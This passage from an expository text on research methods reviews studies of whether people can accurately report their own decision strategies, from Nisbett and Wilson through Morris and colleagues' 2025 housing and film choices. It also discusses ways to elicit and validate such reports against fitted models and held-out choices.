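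On their account, people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. These explanations would then be right whenever the real cause happens to be a plausible one, and an outsider's would be right equally often.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a job applicant's file, in which the experimenters varied five details: whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader could expect to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file estimated the same influences from a one-line description of each detail.

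| Quality rated | Correlation of reports with true effects | Correlation of reports with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to matter, and the observers were just as accurate there (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report must be more accurate than an observer's to show that people are aware of their own thinking.

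The standard is good, but the experiment is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Each correlation is based on only five details, so a value of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.91. The "true effect" of the spilled coffee is also a difference between women who read about it and women who did not. No participant read both versions, so none could report that comparison from memory.

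Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although most of their own predictions about what would influence people were wrong too. They also accepted that their studies could not rule out accurate reports, for instance when people have been told to pay careful attention to their thinking. Some studies fitted their view less well. These compared the weights that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they gave to different facts with the weights their judgements implied, and almost all found at least some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since a clinician can recite the textbook weights without any introspection.

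Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet nobody was running a research programme that continued it. In an experiment Johansson and Hall had reported the year before, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained why they had preferred the rejected face, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Their explanations could not have come from a memory of choosing that face, because they had not chosen it.

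Sceptics still hold the general view that people have limited access to their own minds. Wilson and Dunn argue in *Self-Knowledge* that people's self-knowledge is limited more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they want to avoid unwelcome thoughts. The processes they list are perception, motor learning, personality, attitudes and self-esteem, which are fairly different from counting cues on a screen.

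### The case for asking properly

Three years after Nisbett and Wilson's article, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. They assumed that people can report what they have attended to while it is still in short-term memory, which holds the few things currently in mind. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and people can recall it later, but less completely and with more mistakes. People cannot report what they never attended to. If asked about it, they will infer an answer and may not notice.

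This explains most of the inaccurate reports while allowing that people know something about their own thinking. People choosing stockings don't think "this one is on the right, so it is better", so they have no such thought to recall. Ericsson and Simon listed three faults in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Many of the questions contained enough background for people to answer without consulting their memory, some asked about comparisons or imaginary situations that people had never thought about, and the questions often came too long after the event.

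Under better conditions, reports and behaviour agree closely. In one experiment, people sorted illustrated cards and, on every trial, stated the rule they were following. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Their account also predicts when reports will fail. With practice, familiar steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory. In one study of learning word pairs, people who continued for ten more trials after mastering a list were less likely to mention the links that had helped them learn it. Ericsson and Simon were therefore wary of what they called interpretive probing, in which the researcher asks a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" after a session of many different trials. A person may answer by generalising from a few remembered trials, by redoing a problem and watching what happens, or by describing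 how one ought to do it.

Unfortunately, most researchers who fit models to choices want to ask people about their strategies at the end of the session, because asking earlier might change the choices.

### One hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how accurate such late, general reports are. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. In two studies, people chose between homes to rent. In the third, they chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Each person made 100 choices between two options. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby, and people had to wait seven seconds before answering.

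The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices. One was weighted adding. The others came from three simplifications, alone or together:

- The person looks at a single attribute and ignores the rest. The options always differed on every attribute, so this amounts to take-the-best.
- The person counts some attributes equally and ignores the others.
- The person notes only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much.

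Morris and colleagues used Bayes factors to calculate the probability of each model for each person. They classified only about 40 per cent of people as weighted adders.

After the last choice, people rated how well a plain description of each simplification matched what they had done. They also reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these answers with the models fitted to their choices.

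| | Homes, same problems for everyone | Homes, different problems for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Someone choosing among the six methods at random would name the right one 17 per cent of the time.

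Two features of the design probably helped. The instructions told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it later. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted this as one of the conditions under which reports might be accurate. Around half the people in the housing studies also used a single attribute, so they could achieve a perfect correlation by naming it. Excluding these people lowers the correlations only a little (third row of the table). People may find it harder to describe everyday choices, which come without a table of attributes or an instruction to watch oneself.

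#### Did people know more than an onlooker?

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each of about 420 new people all 100 choices made by one earlier participant and asked for that participant's weights and method. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but their estimates of the weights still correlated less with the fitted weights than the participants' own reports did, by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the whole method correctly, an advantage of roughly ten percentage points.

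So people drew on more than their own choices when they reported their strategies. They may have been introspecting, or they may have known something else that observers didn't, such as that they have always hated small homes. Morris and colleagues think such background knowledge is unlikely to account for everything, because people with more experience of renting or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person demographically. For checking a model, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because either way the report contains information that did not come from the 100 choices.

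People may describe their own strategies more accurately than an observer does and still be less accurate than the model, because an observer watching 100 choices extracts much less from them than a computer that fits six models to all of them at once. Morris and colleagues scored both groups against the fits, so a report could at best match the model. Their design therefore cannot show whether a report would have improved on it.

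### Weights are easier to report than procedures

People reported what had mattered to them much more accurately than the method they had used. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the housing studies. The experts expected an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights, about half the true figure, but their prediction that 36 per cent of people would name the whole method was almost exactly right.

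Classifying a person's strategy depends on the weaker part of their report, the description of their procedure. Suppose Anna says that the first cue mattered most, the second less and the third hardly at all. Her report would be accurate if she added up the cues with weights of 4, 2 and 1, but also if she checked them in that order and stopped at the first one that decided the choice. The two strategies differ in procedure, which she has not described.

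Reported weights can still help estimate a model's parameters. If Anna and Ben both add up weighted cues, the researcher can use their reported weights as a starting point for estimating the real ones, just as a hierarchical model uses the rest of the group. This might help a good deal with 30 choices and nine attributes, since the choices alone would leave most of the weights very uncertain.

#### How many choices is a report worth?

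According to Morris and colleagues, people who used a given simplification were about twice as likely to report using it as people who did not, so such a report roughly doubles the odds that the person used it. This is about as much evidence as one choice that matches a strategy on a diagnostic item, which multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, at an error rate of 0.3.

Suppose strategies A and B are equally common, and two thirds of people report the strategy they really use. A researcher who classifies people from four diagnostic items, tossing a coin when someone's answers split two and two, will get 78 per cent of them right. Using the report to settle the ties instead raises the figure to 83 per cent. Five diagnostic items without a report give 84 per cent.

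When people choose consistently, a report of their strategy gives less evidence than a single choice, because at an error rate of 0.1 a choice that matches one strategy and not another multiplies the odds in favour of the first by nine. After 100 choices like those in Morris and colleagues' study, one more choice makes little difference unless the person's choices were very noisy.

A report could be much more useful when the candidate strategies predict the same choice on every problem, since even doubling the odds is then progress. But comparing reports with fits can't show how accurate the reports are in such cases, because the fits can't distinguish the strategies either. The factor of two comes from cases where choices do separate the strategies, so applying it here is a guess.

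The factor also assumes that errors in the report are independent of chance patterns in the choices. If Ben remembers mostly picking the larger home and concludes that he went by size, a chance run of such picks will mislead both him and the model. Multiplying the two pieces of evidence would then count that run twice.

### When the fit is wrong and the person is right

The fitted model can also be wrong, although it has so far been treated as the truth and anyone who disagreed with it as mistaken. Morris and colleagues simulated people who used known methods, and their procedure identified the right method for roughly 80 to 90 per cent of them. So even if everyone described their method perfectly, roughly 10 to 20 per cent would seem to be wrong.

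To see how much this matters, suppose that a wrong fit and a wrong report are each equally likely to indicate any of the other five methods, and that their errors are unrelated. We can then calculate the share of people who know their method from the share whose reports agree with the fit.

| Fits that are right | People who really know their method, if 35% agree with the fit | If 47% agree |
|---|---|---|
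| 100% | 35% | 47% |
| 85% | 39% | 54% |
| 60% | 52% | 75% |

The simulations suggest the middle row. But each simulated person used one of the six methods throughout, while real people may switch partway or use a method not on the list. Wilcox's and Monroe's results with other models show that fits to real records can go badly wrong, so the last row is possible too.

The same errors make the doubling of the odds an underestimate. Suppose half the people use a simplification, and 70 per cent of them report it, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Users are then 2.8 times as likely to report it, but a fit that puts 15 per cent of people in the wrong group will reduce the apparent ratio to 2.0. For this reason, Morris and colleagues call their accuracy figures lower bounds.

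A baseline of 17 per cent, the success rate of a random guess among six methods, can be too low. If the most popular method is the best fit for 30 per cent of people and everybody reports using it, 30 per cent of reports will match the fits even if nobody knows anything about their own strategy. The observers' success rate, roughly a quarter for homes and over a third for films, is a fairer baseline. Researchers can also estimate a baseline without observers by pairing each person's report with the fit of another person chosen at random and counting how often the two agree.

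### Four ways of asking

#### Ratings

Ratings are easy to collect, and every person answers the same question, so the answers are easy to compare with parameters. Their weakness is that the question names the strategy. Ericsson and Simon compare asking "Did you use X as a subgoal?" with asking whether the person used any subgoals, and if so which, and with recording that someone mentioned X unprompted. All three can indicate that the person used X, but a person can answer "yes" to the first question without remembering anything. A list of strategies may also leave out the one the person used. Morris and colleagues guarded against some of these problems by describing each simplification next to its opposite and testing whether people had understood the descriptions.

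People can also rate the options before they choose. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to 3 dollars, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time.

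#### Free descriptions

Asking people to describe their strategy in their own words avoids suggesting an answer, but someone then has to decide which strategy each description matches. Morris and colleagues asked for such descriptions before showing people the list of simplifications, but they have not analysed the answers.

Ericsson and Simon describe an older study of concept learning that suggests a way to avoid that judgement. People wrote down the rule they were using to sort a set of items, in about eight words on average. A week later they sorted the items again from their own notes, and strangers sorted them from the same notes. The writers' second sorts matched the strangers' sorts more closely than they matched the writers' own first sorts. So the writers had known something at the time that their notes left out, but other people could follow what remained. A researcher could give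 Anna's description to two strangers, ask them to use it to answer her 40 problems, and see how many of her choices they reproduce.

#### Thinking aloud

A person who thinks aloud says whatever comes to mind while choosing, so the report does not depend on memory of earlier trials. If Anna says "this one has the league team, so that one" and moves on, she has described a single step of take-the-best as it happened. Ericsson and Simon found that thinking aloud may slow people a little but does not change how they solve problems. Asking people to explain their choices can change how they choose, because they have to think of reasons they would not otherwise have considered.

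Omissions from a report are harder to interpret than what it includes, because people tend to stop talking when a problem becomes difficult and to leave out steps that have become automatic. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is reliable only for what it contains. Anna's sentence is therefore good evidence that she used the first cue but only weak evidence that she ignored the second. If she has to open a box to see each cue, as in the hidden-box experiments, the record of her searches can show whether she looked at the second. Another option is to stop her after a few randomly chosen problems and ask what she just considered. Her memory will still be fresh, though the questions may make her more careful on the next problem.

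#### Submitting a strategy

Economists can ask people for a complete strategy and then play it for money on their behalf, which gives people a reason to be accurate. Selten proposed this method in 1967, and researchers have applied it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

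Choices in this game often reveal very little about a player's strategy. If Anna and her partner cooperate in all ten rounds, she might be following Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, or Grim, which cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for ever. Her choices are the same under both because the strategies differ only after a defection. If her partner had defected in round 4 alone, both strategies would have defected in round 5, but Tit-for-Tat would have cooperated again from round 6 while Grim would have kept defecting. If Anna submits a strategy, she has to specify what she would do in that case, which distinguishes the two.

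Asking people to reconstruct a strategy from a record of choices is a poor substitute. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people looked at histories of play and built a model of the strategy behind them, and they could identify several kinds of strategy. When more than one strategy fitted a history equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes defection. When their strategies did not fit, these were usually more complicated than necessary. People who infer their own strategy from memories of their choices may well show the same tendencies.

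Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, elicited people's strategies and found that three simple ones, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Grim, made up the majority. The mix varied systematically with the conditions of the game. They then estimated the strategies statistically from people's round-by-round choices alone and compared the estimates with the strategies people had submitted. This is model recovery with real people instead of simulated ones. The estimation worked fairly well, but only under certain conditions.

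Submitted strategies have drawbacks too. Romero and Rosokha (2023) point out that experiments differ greatly in how much freedom they give people to specify a strategy, and that the least flexible ask them to pick from a fixed list. People whose strategy is not on the list have to choose the nearest one, and the data will not show that they did. Having to plan for every contingency may also lead people to submit a tidier strategy than they would follow if they decided round by round.

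The method need not be limited to games. A researcher could ask Anna to write a rule for comparing cities and pay her for each of 20 new pairs that the rule gets right. But her rule would show what she thinks works, and she might not have followed it in her first 40 choices.

### Keeping the report separate from the fit

A person's report is independent evidence of their strategy only if the model fit has not influenced how the researcher interprets it. Suppose Anna writes, "I went by the league team unless the other city had a lot more going for it." She might have used weighted adding with a large weight on the league team, or take-the-best with a few lapses. A researcher who already knows that take-the-best fits her choices best will be tempted to interpret her report as take-the-best, and will then count the agreement as confirmation.

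The researcher should therefore collect the reports, and write down the rules for turning them into strategies, before fitting any models. The rules should cover sentences like Anna's and include a category for accounts that match no strategy. Two people who have not seen the participants' choices should code the reports separately, and the researcher should state how often they agreed.

Researchers can easily let the model fit influence the self-report measure by accident. Morris and colleagues asked for attribute weights in three formats, to suit people who used different methods, and combined them into one set, apparently by averaging the formats according to how probable each method was. If those probabilities came from people's choices, then the choices also influenced the reported weights. The results were similar when the answers were combined in other ways, so this did little harm,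 but it could matter in a small study with noisy fits. Similarly, a researcher who uses the reports to adjust people's probabilities of belonging to each type in a mixture model cannot then cite the types' agreement with the reports as a check.

#### Predicting choices that nobody has fitted

Comparing a person's reported strategy with the fitted model can show that they disagree, but not which is wrong. A better test is to use each to predict choices that the researcher left out of the fitting.

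Suppose again that A and B are equally common, the error rate is 0.3, and two thirds of people report the strategy they use. The researcher sets aside ten diagnostic items per person to test predictions. Predicting that everyone uses A will be right on 50 per cent of these items, and predicting from each person's report will be right on 57 per cent. Predicting from the strategy suggested by five of the person's other diagnostic choices will be right on 63 per cent. No method could exceed 70 per cent, because people make errors on the rest. With 100 people, the accuracy of the report-based predictions has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so their advantage over the 50 per cent baseline would be visible. With 20 people, the standard error is 5.3 points, and useful reports would often appear to add nothing.

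The important comparison is with the prediction from the person's own five choices. If a report predicts better than the group's most common strategy but adds nothing to the person's own fit, the result shows only that people know something about themselves. Researchers can test whether the report adds anything by combining it with the fit, for instance by using the report to set the prior probability of each strategy, and checking whether the combination predicts the held-out choices better than the fit alone.

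Zylberberg and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the snack prices. They predicted each choice in two ways, from the prices the person had stated and from values inferred from that person's other choices. The second method had to estimate a value for each of the 60 snacks from about 200 choices, which invites overfitting, but the test used only choices left out of the estimate. The inferred values predicted better for 26 of the 30 people. When the researchers simulated people whose choices did follow the stated prices, the stated prices predicted better, so the test did not automatically favour inferred values. In this case, people's choices were more informative about their preferences than their stated prices were. However, people stated the prices before choosing, and the prices described value rather than procedure, so the result does not carry over directly to reports of strategies.

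The timing of the held-out choices also matters. If they come from the same session and Anna reports at the end, she may have based her report on her memory of those choices. If they come from a later session, her report may have influenced them, because a person who has just said she goes by the league team may take care to do so. Comparing her with people who attended both sessions but did not describe their strategy in between would show how much the question changed behaviour.

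Preferences can also change during an experiment. In the snack experiment, people who saw the same pair twice were more likely to repeat their choice when the two trials were close together. A model in which each snack's value rose when the person chose it and fell when they rejected it, by 18 cents on average, explained the choices better than the fixed prices did. If Anna's account of her first 40 choices predicts the next 40 badly, she may have described herself wrongly or she may have changed. To judge which is more likely, the researcher can check how well her first 40 choices predict the next 40. If they predict no better than her account does, the poor prediction is not specific to her account.
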